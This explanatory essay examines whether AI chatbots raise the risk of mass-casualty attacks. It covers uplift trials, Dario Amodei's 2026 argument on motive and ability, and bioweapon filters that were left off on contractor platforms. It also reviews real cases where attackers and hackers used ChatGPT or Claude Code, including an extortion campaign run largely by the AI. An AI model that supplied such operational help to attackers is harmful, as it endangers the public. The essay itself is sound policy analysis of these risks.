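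Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, about two and a half times as high. This fits Amodei's summary that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

However, a plan's score doesn't measure its likelihood of success. If a project has ten necessary steps, a plan that gets six right still fails, as does one that gets two right. The better plan may be easier to fix, but the ratio of the scores doesn't show how much easier. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the averages. And because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement.

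Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the test into a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The tasks stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful.

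The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but not a tripling. If AI had tripled the chance of completing the whole core set from 6.6%, about 15 people in the AI group would have finished. A tripling looks unlikely, although the true starting rate is uncertain because so few people finished.

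A small benefit could still matter over a long project. If an attack requires three difficult steps in a row and AI makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three becomes about 2.7 times as high (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The trial's results are consistent with such an effect but do not establish it.

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial limited to work on a computer. They gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had results from experts using the internet on four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

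The benefit seems to be large on written tasks and small in laboratory work, which is a problem for Joy's prediction that knowledge alone would be enough. Everyone in the laboratory trial had the internet, and half also had an AI system that could explain the work, yet 144 out of 153 did not finish the core tasks. They had only weeks to learn manual skills, which require practice as well as advice.

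Relying on this result for long would be a mistake, because the models were from mid-2025 and much stronger ones are now available. A better model might identify what a novice is doing wrong from a description or a photograph, which is closer to the patient technical support that Amodei worries about. Laboratory equipment that a model can operate directly would remove some of the manual work. But better answers to written questions are weak evidence that novices now do better in the laboratory, because models already gave good answers in 2025 and most of the novices still failed.

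### What an uplift trial holds fixed

Trial organisers recruit willing participants and decide what they will make, and the participants do not risk arrest or infection with a deadly disease. A trial therefore measures ability, but it cannot show how many people would want to attempt an attack, or how many of those would choose disease over a gun.

In some exercises, participants act out a motive they don't have. Researchers at RAND asked small teams, some with AI and some without, to play attackers planning a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that plans made with AI and plans made without it did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

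Trials measure some persistence, because participants can lose interest or give up, but the trials are short. Anthropic's planning trial lasted two days and the laboratory trial one summer, while Righetti's survey suggested that most successful attackers with only a bachelor's degree would need six months or more. Volunteers with a supervisor and a timetable may also persist for longer than a person working alone in secret, or for less time than someone as obsessed as Kaczynski, so it is hard to say whether trials overstate or understate an attacker's persistence.

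For some purposes none of this matters. Uplift is a ratio:

Uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success with other help

The five-factor product from the beginning includes the share of people who want mass death and the share who choose this weapon. If AI changes neither share, both cancel when the risk with AI is divided by the risk without it, so a researcher can estimate how much AI multiplies the risk without knowing anything about motive. Righetti's AI scenario drops this fixed-motive assumption, so the shares don't cancel there.

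The ratio also doesn't measure the original risk. In the first invented run, an attack succeeded about once in 20 years. If AI tripled the chance of success, the interval would fall to about seven years. In the second run, it would fall from 2,000 years to about 670. The uplift is the same in both runs, so a trial would give the same result for both. Yet a government would have good reason to treat the first as an emergency and the second as one danger among many.

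The ratio of success rates is also hard to interpret when nobody in the control group can do the task. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person in a hundred succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, even though the chance of success with AI is only 1%. Researchers should then report the chance of success itself. So the share of novices who finished the laboratory tasks with AI, 5.2%, may be as useful as the comparison with the control group.

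### Whether developers can leave motive out

Developers have a practical reason to focus on ability. A company controls its model's behavior and can test the model before release, but has no way to survey would-be attackers, who are very rare and would not answer honestly. Amodei writes that the motives of disturbed loners "can change for any reason or no reason", so even a good survey might soon be out of date.

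This is a good reason for adding an inexpensive safeguard. By Amodei's figures, the filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A filter is worth that price even if there are very few attackers, provided one of them could kill a million people. Joy's relinquishment would have cost far more. The filters' main drawback besides expense is that they sometimes block legitimate biologists' requests, which is partly why Anthropic lets approved organisations apply for a model with fewer restrictions.

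That reason is weaker when a company wants to say how dangerous its product is. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It commits to assessing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. The absolute risk depends on how many people try to misuse the model. If Anthropic's estimate of that number is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, its estimate of the risk is at least as uncertain, however carefully it has tested the model.

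According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that its bioweapon filters did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, but many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

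Judged by ability alone, this was a serious failure, because tens of thousands of people could use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without filters. But if one person in ten million wants mass death, a random sample of that many people would have only about a one in 200 chance of including one. At Bostrom's guess of more than one in a million, the chance would be at least about one in 20. Contractors are not a random sample, and someone who wanted an unfiltered model would have had a reason to apply. The low odds also mean that 11 months without a known attack would be no evidence that such people don't exist.

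Companies do know something about what their users want, because they see the requests that their filters block. Anthropic also includes threat intelligence among its protections. A company could publish how many accounts repeatedly asked for help with a mass-casualty weapon, and how many of those came back after a refusal. Most would belong to curious people, novelists, safety testers and teenagers testing limits, so the count would be much higher than the number of attackers. It would still be useful to know whether the count was rising, and whether the people who persisted were asking about disease or guns.

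## Dario Amodei's 2026 essay on motive and ability

Anthropic left motive almost entirely out of its rules, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about it at some length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The essay's second section is about people who would use AI for mass destruction, and its heading, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", comes from Bill Joy. In a note, Amodei recalls reading Joy's essay when it came out and says it had a "profound impact" on him. He still considers it too pessimistic, and he does not think giving up whole areas of technology, as Joy proposed, is the answer.

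### What Amodei took from Joy

Amodei quotes the passage in which Joy compares nuclear weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but cuts two ideas that Joy relied on heavily. Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would enable people to use the new technologies, and that self-replication would hugely amplify the destruction.

Amodei doesn't agree with Joy's claim about knowledge, so it makes sense that he drops it. He fears that an AI system could guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, helping whenever something went wrong. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which most novices failed with or without a chatbot, is strong evidence against Joy's claim and weaker evidence against Amodei's.

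Later in the section, Amodei returns to self-replication without naming Joy. He expects little from vaccines and other defences, because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment.

Amodei also reads into the passage the idea that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, which he says Joy is "pointing to". But Joy refers there only to "extreme evil" and "extreme individuals", without saying what such people want. He came closest to discussing motive in his remarks on Kaczynski and on the vengeful biologist in Frank Herbert's novel. Both men were highly educated before they turned to killing, whereas Amodei mainly worries that murderous people will no longer need training.

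The theory is therefore largely Amodei's own. He had already put it forward in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

### Why skill and motive seldom meet

Amodei suggests that people with more ability to cause mass destruction may tend to have less motive to do so. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would want to kill huge numbers of people only out of "pure malice, intense grievance, or instability". A disturbed loner may have the motive but can't make the weapon. Friedman made a similar point in 2001, when he remarked that people are rarely evil, educated and suicidal at once.

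Amodei argues that AI would break the link between motive and ability by giving a loner the abilities of a virologist. He worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it."

Amodei gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose 30,000 people have the skill to make a biological weapon, which is close to Righetti's estimate of how many biologists with doctorates could do the laboratory work. If one in a million of them wants mass death, the expected number of attackers is 0.03, or about a 3% chance that at least one exists. Then suppose AI gives the same skill to a billion other people, of whom one in 100,000 wants mass death. That makes 10,000 people with both motive and ability. If one in 10,000 of them follows through, there is one attack.

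The table below repeats the calculation with different assumptions about the correlation.

| Assumption about motive | Skilled people who want mass death | Unskilled people who want mass death | Attacks by the unskilled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people are ten times less likely to want it | 0.03 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Both groups are equally likely to want it (one in a million) | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
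| Skilled people are ten times more likely to want it | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The correlation matters less than Amodei's presentation suggests. Without it, the number of unskilled attackers falls by a factor of ten, but the unskilled group is still more than 30,000 times larger than the skilled one. On these figures, AI would add many potential attackers even if biologists were as likely as everyone else to want to kill.

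The correlation matters more for interpreting the past. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills for such an attack don't necessarily want to carry one out. If Amodei is right, we can infer a lot about biologists from the rarity of attacks, but very little about people who could never have finished the degree.

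### Are biologists less dangerous or more?

Righetti's model appears to contradict Amodei. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are 30 times as likely as people without a science degree to try to make an epidemic weapon in a given year. The biosecurity experts and superforecasters in Righetti's survey also thought biologists were far more likely to try. Biologists know that the option exists, and their better chance of success makes the effort more worthwhile. One of Righetti's examples was Bruce Ivins, the probable anthrax attacker.

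But Amodei's claim is about who wants to kill a huge number of people, and Righetti's rates are about who tries to do it with a virus, so both could be right. Suppose that each year one biologist in a million comes to want mass death, and 30% of those biologists try to cause it with a virus. Among everyone else, one person in 100,000 comes to want mass death, but only 0.1% of them try to use a virus. The yearly rates of trying are then 0.3 per million for biologists and 0.01 per million for everyone else, which are the rates Righetti uses.

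Righetti assumed that people without a science degree would try to use disease as a weapon twice as often if AI could coach them. If AI made them as likely as biologists to choose disease, they would try 300 times as often in this example. Amodei's fear is closer to the second figure, but it rests on a guess about how murderous people choose weapons. Tests of what AI systems can do will not show whether that guess is right.

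Amodei says the correlation exists partly because skilled people have more to lose and partly because unstable people tend to lack the discipline that training requires. A chatbot can give a loner technical knowledge without giving him a career to protect, so fear of losing a career would no longer restrain everyone who has the skill. It is much less clear that a chatbot can give him discipline. AI agents that complete long tasks by themselves could replace some of it, at least for planning and other computer work, but somebody would still have to persist through repeated failures in the laboratory.

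### Educated terrorists

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies in a note that this could be a selection effect. If an attack is difficult, nearly everyone who succeeds at it must be capable, even if few capable people want to try.

In the invented example, the unskilled people who want mass death outnumber the skilled ones by more than 300,000 to one. Before AI, though, only the skilled ones would succeed. A historian who studied only successful attacks would conclude that mass murderers are highly educated, and would never learn of the 10,000 unskilled people who wanted the same thing. Amodei predicts that many of them would start to kill if they gained the ability.

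The reasoning is correct, but it explains only difficult attacks. A suicide bomber needs little education, so if educated people are common among suicide bombers too, difficulty can't be the reason. Recruiters may prefer educated volunteers because they are more reliable. That would also be selection, but by an organisation, so it would tell us little about people acting alone.

Simple poisons provide a better test. Of the 12 deadliest lone attackers in Binder's database, only one is known to have had an advanced education. This fits Amodei's prediction that less able people will commit crimes that require little ability. But most people don't have an advanced education, so one in 12 is roughly what we might expect if education made no difference.

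Amodei names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as rare cases of attackers with both skill and motive. He says none of them used a contagious disease because making or obtaining one was beyond even their abilities. This is plausible for Aum, which tried to make biological weapons and failed. But there is no sign that Kaczynski wanted to spread a disease, and whoever sent the anthrax letters warned the recipients. Like Joy in his aside about Kaczynski, Amodei assumes that such attackers would have switched to a deadlier weapon if they could have.

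Amodei also mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo the leader of Aum. Shoko Asahara led the sect, and Endo, who had trained in virology, ran its biological programme. The error was still in the essay in September 2026. It matters a little to the argument because it combines the leader's motive and the virologist's training in one person. Each man had only one of the two, so Aum is a good example of the separation between motive and ability that Amodei describes. The sect overcame that separation by recruiting, long before AI chatbots could have supplied the expertise.

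### "The best objection"

Amodei then raises what he calls "the best objection", that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon may not want to. Disturbed people behave unpredictably, and they may dislike a weapon that could infect them, doesn't suit the military fantasies many of them have, and is hard to aim at particular people. Even with AI guidance, the work might take months, and most of them may not have the patience.

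Amodei says he has rarely seen anyone raise this objection. That may be true of debates about AI, but terrorism researchers have made similar points since Jenkins wrote about nuclear terrorism in the 1970s. Mauroni, who has long been sceptical of warnings about bioterrorism, asks why a disturbed person with a high-school education wouldn't simply buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall. He also challenges people who warn of AI-assisted attacks to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions.

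Case studies of past plots give some evidence about plotters' patience. Righetti compared them and concluded that the number of plotters still working roughly halves each time the required effort doubles. Among those who put in at least a month, Righetti estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. The survey's median answers were lower for the longer periods, at about 15% for six months and 5% for a year. Most of the past plots involved guns or bombs, so these are rough guesses about laboratory work.

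If these figures are roughly right, they support the objection, but AI could weaken it by shortening projects. Cutting a project from a year to three months would raise the share who finish from 8% to 32%, even if nobody became more patient. An AI system that made the work clearer but no faster would raise that share much less.

In a note, Amodei adds that styles of murder come and go "almost as a grotesque sort of fad." Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors. Mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, while serial killing declined. Amodei says no technological change triggered this shift, and violent people were copying each other.

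Shooters do copy earlier attacks. Righetti cites research suggesting that news coverage of public shootings leads to more of them, and many later school shooters studied the 1999 attack at Columbine High School. Amodei is probably wrong to rule out technology, though. DNA profiling made it easier to catch a murderer before the next killing, which may be one reason serial killers became rarer. Still, easy access to guns made school shootings possible but does not explain when they became common, because Americans had had that access for generations before.

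### How well the replies work

Amodei considers the objection "very flimsy protection to rely on", and he gives several replies.

His first reply is that motives can change at any time. Past fashions in murder support this, as does the history of terrorism. Righetti reports that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and that people with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. A single notorious biological attack might lead to a similar rise. An average yearly rate would then be misleading, because there could be no attacks for decades and then several close together.

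But if motives are unpredictable, attackers may also never turn to biology. The COVID-19 pandemic showed everybody how much harm a virus can do, yet Righetti notes that it doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Methods of killing also spread through examples that are easy to copy. Somebody can imitate a shooting within days of seeing it on the news, whereas a laboratory project takes months, during which the impulse can fade. The possibility that motives will change is a good reason to take precautions, but we can't infer from it how likely an attack is.

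Amodei also argues that the objection overlooks ideological terrorists, who are often willing to work on a plot for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did. He is right that they are patient, but patient terrorists usually have a cause and a community, which give them reasons to avoid using a contagious disease. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first hesitated to use several aircraft on September 11 because the plan was so large and complex.

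People who act alone may be more willing to kill indiscriminately, since they have fewer allies to protect, but they have nobody to keep them working. So patience may also be negatively correlated with the willingness to kill indiscriminately, and AI does not obviously break that correlation. The September 11 hijackers had an organisation that could recruit skilled people and pay for training, so they would have needed AI less than a loner would.

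His remaining argument is that somebody will probably want to kill as many people as possible "sooner or later", that this aim points towards biological weapons, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". The motive has already arisen, in Aum and in the students who founded R.I.S.E. in 1972. But nobody with this motive has yet chosen a workable method, persisted and succeeded, and a successful attack could be a very long time away. If the yearly chance of one is 1%, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance in a century is about 1%.

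Amodei adds that advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract a different kind of attacker. Joy had raised the same possibility. An untrained loner would probably be the last to get such a weapon.

Amodei's conclusion is more moderate than some of these replies. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he expects the danger to build up "across millions of people and a few years of time", and he says casualties could be in the millions. As with Rees's warnings, the possible scale justifies precautions even if an attack is not likely.

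### School shootings as a comparison

Amodei supports his prediction about unskilled people by pointing to school shootings, which take little ability. These shootings show that some people with no special training will kill strangers and acquaintances when they have an easy way to do it.

The Columbine attack also supports Amodei's argument. The two attackers planned for about a year and put large bombs in the school cafeteria. The bombs failed to go off, but they could have killed hundreds of people. The attackers had more patience than the stereotype of a disturbed teenager suggests, and they wanted to kill more people than they could with guns. But they attacked their own school, and a disease would not have let them choose their victims or watch the attack happen.

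Public shootings, including those at schools, can also help estimate the number of attackers. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, roughly five public shootings a year kill four or more people. That is one attacker per 68 million people per year, or about 15 a year among a billion people. This rate is probably too high for the world as a whole, because such shootings are unusually common in the United States.

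Fifteen a year is far below the 10,000 people with a motive in the invented example. If one in 100 of these attackers used disease instead and succeeded, there would be an attack about every seven years, compared with about every 670 years if one in 10,000 did. Even with an estimate based on actual violence, the frequency of attacks depends mainly on how many attackers would switch to disease and persist.

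Nobody has good evidence on whether these figures are too low or too high. They could be too low because, as with simple poisons, someone who wants to kill millions might never bother with a shooting. They could be too high because most mass shooters may not want to kill anyone beyond the people they can see. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he could.

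### Responses to the essay

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the objection as "People Don't Do Things". He writes that people who seriously try to cause mass destruction are rare and usually bad at it, or the world would already look very different even without AI. He still agrees with Amodei, because the damage from such attacks follows a power law, in which a few events cause most of the harm. Even after many feeble attempts, the first competent one could therefore be a catastrophe.

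Rees gave Pinker much the same answer. It leaves open how often competent attempts will occur, which was the point of the objection.

Mowshowitz also concludes that making misuse "sufficiently hard and annoying" works in practice, because most attackers won't get around safeguards even though determined people can. He doubts that this is the best long-term solution. The objection to Amodei's argument therefore partly supports his safeguards. If would-be attackers give up easily, a filter that delays them by a few weeks could stop many of them. It would do less against the patient ideologues whom Amodei cites to answer the objection.

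*Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a University of Virginia author's post about the essay, calls the changing relationship between motive and ability "the key point" for biosecurity. The post extends the argument to people who are "merely reckless". A negative correlation between skill and malice would not protect against a careless amateur. Amodei's own section is almost entirely about deliberate attacks, though the passage he quotes from Joy also mentions accidents.

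Other specialists think Amodei has focused on the wrong people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Transformer argues that with AI, a disgruntled virologist is still more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to do harm. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the field has fixated too much on novices and that the real danger lies with actors in the middle of the range.

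Amodei acknowledges that AI could help experts do more damage, but his argument contrasts two extremes, the virologist and the disturbed loner. People in between could matter just as much. Suppose 20 million people have a science degree, one in 200,000 of them wants mass death, and one in 100 of those follows through because the work is more familiar to them. That gives 100 people with the motive and one attack, as many as a billion unskilled people produced in the earlier example. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons fits this middle group better than it fits the loner.

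## People who have used AI in attacks, and what they wanted

Since January 2025 there has been some direct evidence of what murderous people do with AI, which tests of AI systems can't show. Police have read the chat records of several attackers, and AI companies have described users they caught. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. So many people now use chatbots that some of these plotters would probably have consulted one whatever they were planning, much as earlier plotters used search engines. The useful details are what they wanted and whether the answers helped.

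### Two attacks on New Year's Day

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured several people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks.

Livelsberger apparently wanted publicity. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the nation's troubles in his notes. Officials said his writings showed that he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*.

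The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped somebody build a device (The Nightly, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber reportedly used generative AI including ChatGPT*). OpenAI said the chatbot had given the bomber information already public on the internet, along with warnings (Carrier Management, 2025). If so, ChatGPT probably did little more than save a trained soldier some searching.

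Earlier the same day, a supporter of Islamic State drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, but his weapon was a rented vehicle. The attacker who had asked a chatbot about explosives killed only himself because he did not want to kill anyone else.

An article from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, uses the smart glasses to illustrate a theory by Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism. Cronin holds that violent extremists typically adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to hide. This partly supports the switching assumption, since it suggests that extremists would take up a biological weapon if it became as convenient as a drone. But a cheap, simple weapon can still do something that the attacker doesn't want.

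### The Palm Springs bomber

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, came closest among people known to have used AI in attacks to having the motive that the argument about single attackers depends on. On 17 May 2025 he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring four people and destroying much of the building.

Bartkus was an adherent of efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, which holds that exterminating all conscious beings would be good. In a recording he left behind, he said he hoped to sterilise the planet of "the disease of life" (quoted in Pozzoli, 2025, *Murder of the Universe?*). *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) explains that efilism differs from nihilism because it is a moral doctrine. Its followers believe that life inevitably brings suffering and that ending it is therefore a duty.

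This is very close to strong negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman listed in 2023 as a possible reason for wanting human extinction, while noting that no violent group held it. Pozzoli knows of no violence connected with efilism before Palm Springs. So a motive that had existed mainly in philosophy papers and on internet forums led to an attack within two years. Adding Bartkus to Asahara and the two founders of R.I.S.E. would raise the estimated share of such people only from one in four billion to one in three billion, but he would be the first addition to the list of known cases in decades.

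Investigators have identified little that the AI system contributed. Records from a chat application show that in late January 2025 Bartkus looked up how to make powerful explosions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. By then he was already experienced. An ABC News report carried by WDBO describes videos, going back at least six years, that appear to show him testing homemade explosives.

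Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, who shared his views, sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. Park stayed with him for two weeks that winter, and they ran experiments in a garage. Park had been buying such chemicals since 2022, long before the chatbot queries, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the charges. The chatbot may have made the bomb more powerful, but Bartkus would very likely have built one without it.

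#### Why he used a bomb

Bartkus used an AI system to ask about a conventional explosive. This is weak evidence against the switching assumption, because no deadlier weapon was easy to get. Until the month of the bombing, Anthropic did not think any of its models might seriously help a novice with a biological weapon. Bartkus also had six years' practice with explosives, so we would expect him to use them whether or not he would have switched to a deadlier weapon had one been easy to get.

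Bartkus's choice of target is more informative, because he could have driven the same bomb anywhere. He went to a clinic that was closed that Saturday, whereas a bomber who wanted as many deaths as possible would have looked for a crowd. He said in the recording that he had chosen the clinic as a symbol of the belief that having children is good, and that his aim was "to get people's attention". He tried to livestream the attack, and prepared a website that answered likely questions about efilism and listed further reading. He also complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilist ideas.

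Other accounts describe an even narrower aim. According to Fox News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect identified, investigators release more details*, officials said he meant to destroy the embryos stored at the clinic, but none were damaged. In Fox 11's *'He was anti test tube'*, his father told reporters that his son only opposed test-tube babies and was not out to kill. The recording contradicts the father about his son's beliefs, but the attack fits the father's account fairly well.

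Bartkus held one of the most extreme aims a person can have, but he still needed living people to hear his argument. In that respect he behaved like the terrorists Jenkins described in the 1970s, who wanted a lot of people watching.

It is also unclear whether Bartkus would have wanted an epidemic. He wrote in his manifesto, as quoted by Baumgartner, that death should be "preferably peaceful rather than some disease or accident". A disease that killed a million people would cause enormous suffering and leave billions of others alive to have children, which would be a poor result by his own principles. An efilist might accept that suffering as a step towards extinction, and Bartkus was willing to injure strangers with a bomb. He might well have used a device that ended all life at once, but nobody has one, and being willing to use it does not imply being willing to spend a year making a disease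 that kills a small fraction of humanity.

Bartkus's case is therefore good evidence for the supply assumption but weak evidence about switching. His persistence is also hard to interpret, because experiments with explosives give quick results and he had a companion for part of the time.

#### People who say that no lives matter

Baumgartner places the bombing in a wider trend that American officials call nihilistic violent extremism. Much of it comes from online communities that admire school shooters and serial killers. By 2025 the FBI was investigating more than 250 cases involving one such network, 764, which also sexually exploits children. An offshoot called No Lives Matter says its aim is social collapse and total annihilation.

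A slogan in favour of killing everybody has spread among teenagers in a few years, for reasons that have little to do with better weapons. This is a problem for the assumption that motives are fixed. If even a small share of these teenagers mean it, more people want mass death than older cases suggest.

So far their violence has taken a familiar form. Baumgartner discusses two school shooters, one of whom had written the group's name in his manifesto. They opened fire at their own schools in December 2024 and January 2025, and together killed three people. Both hoped to be counted among earlier mass killers, which a slow, anonymous epidemic would not have achieved. Their hope suggests that copying a particular style of attack was part of their aim.

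### Later attacks and plots

The deadliest of these attacks by an individual was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The attacker killed eight people and injured 27 before shooting herself. Euronews (2026) reports that she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that an OpenAI employee had flagged her conversations beforehand, but that nobody told the authorities. Her motive was unclear at the time. Somebody with a gun does not need a chatbot to attack a school, so ChatGPT probably added little to what she could do.

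The case does show that a chatbot company can sometimes learn of a motive before anyone else does, because people who ask an AI system for help have to describe at least part of what they want. A report to the police might have helped more here than any restriction on technical knowledge.

Groups have used AI too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators said the cell included several doctors. They chose explosives even though their training was closer to biology.

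Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, that the group was enthusiastic about AI. The Decoder reports that some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional. One faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Advice from a chatbot did not replace practice, as the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial also found.

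Two cases from the autumn of 2026 involve poison. In one, a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old Ohio man in October for possessing the toxin ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). The same man had been convicted over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge, according to *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges* (Salley, 2026). If prosecutors prove the charge, he will be an example of someone moving from explosives to a biological weapon, as the switching assumption predicts. But ricin does not spread from person to person, he is charged with possession and not an attack, and the reported charges do not mention AI.

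The other case does involve a chatbot. In November a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife detailed instructions for poisoning him. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that the police investigated. The alleged plot had one intended victim and resembles the cases in Binder's database, where most people who used poison alone had private or criminal reasons. If AI makes poisoning easier, the first effect may be more murders of spouses.

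### Money, secrets and politics

AI companies see far more misuse than the police do, and most of the misuse they have described was done for money or power. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers extortion, ransomware sales, North Koreans who fraudulently got remote jobs, and a Chinese hacking campaign. In the extortion case, which attracted the most attention, one hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data in about a month from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

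AI clearly changed the outcome in this case. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude had carried out the operation from start to finish, and that one person could now do what would once have taken a team. Friedman and Robb predicted this change. But this hacker wanted money, so he needed his victims to survive and be able to pay.

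A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described six cyber operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who ran it | Aim | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking hackers, probably working for the state | Espionage, mainly on Ukraine and military drones | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Espionage | About 50 organisations targeted |
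| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Money | Data on thousands of organisations taken through one software company |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Money | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| A group selling fake access to Claude | Money | No figure |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Politics | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |

Three of the six operations were for money, two for espionage and one for a political cause. None of the operators in the table set out to kill people, though stolen drone designs could help an army do so. Anthropic also describes nine influence operations, whose operators included governments, propaganda outlets and commercial firms. In one fraud, a company used 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 users of its dating apps in two weeks. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable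 or new, so the counts don't show how common each motive is among its malicious users.

The hacktivist is the best example yet of a superempowered individual. Working alone, the hacktivist broke into the systems of European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. The hacktivist then built a search engine with tens of millions of entries that let anyone look up the targeted movement's supporters by name. All this required only stolen access to an AI service and freely available tools, whereas Snowden, who did comparable damage to an institution, needed a job inside it.

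This person also resembles Friedman's angry man, with a grievance against particular opponents and a wish to expose them. Publishing people's names and political opinions can put them in danger, but wanting to expose people is much less extreme than wanting them all dead.

Anthropic concludes that AI has given criminals and state hackers similar abilities, so the two groups now differ mainly in intent. If that is right, motive is becoming more important in explaining who does what, and its absence from most AI safety rules is harder to defend, at least in computer security.

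#### Why computer crime says little about mass killing

The record of computer crime strongly supports the premise that technology spreads ability. It also shows that criminals quickly switch to better tools, but they do so to pursue aims they already had. A thief's use of AI to steal more is therefore no evidence that a gunman would start growing a virus.

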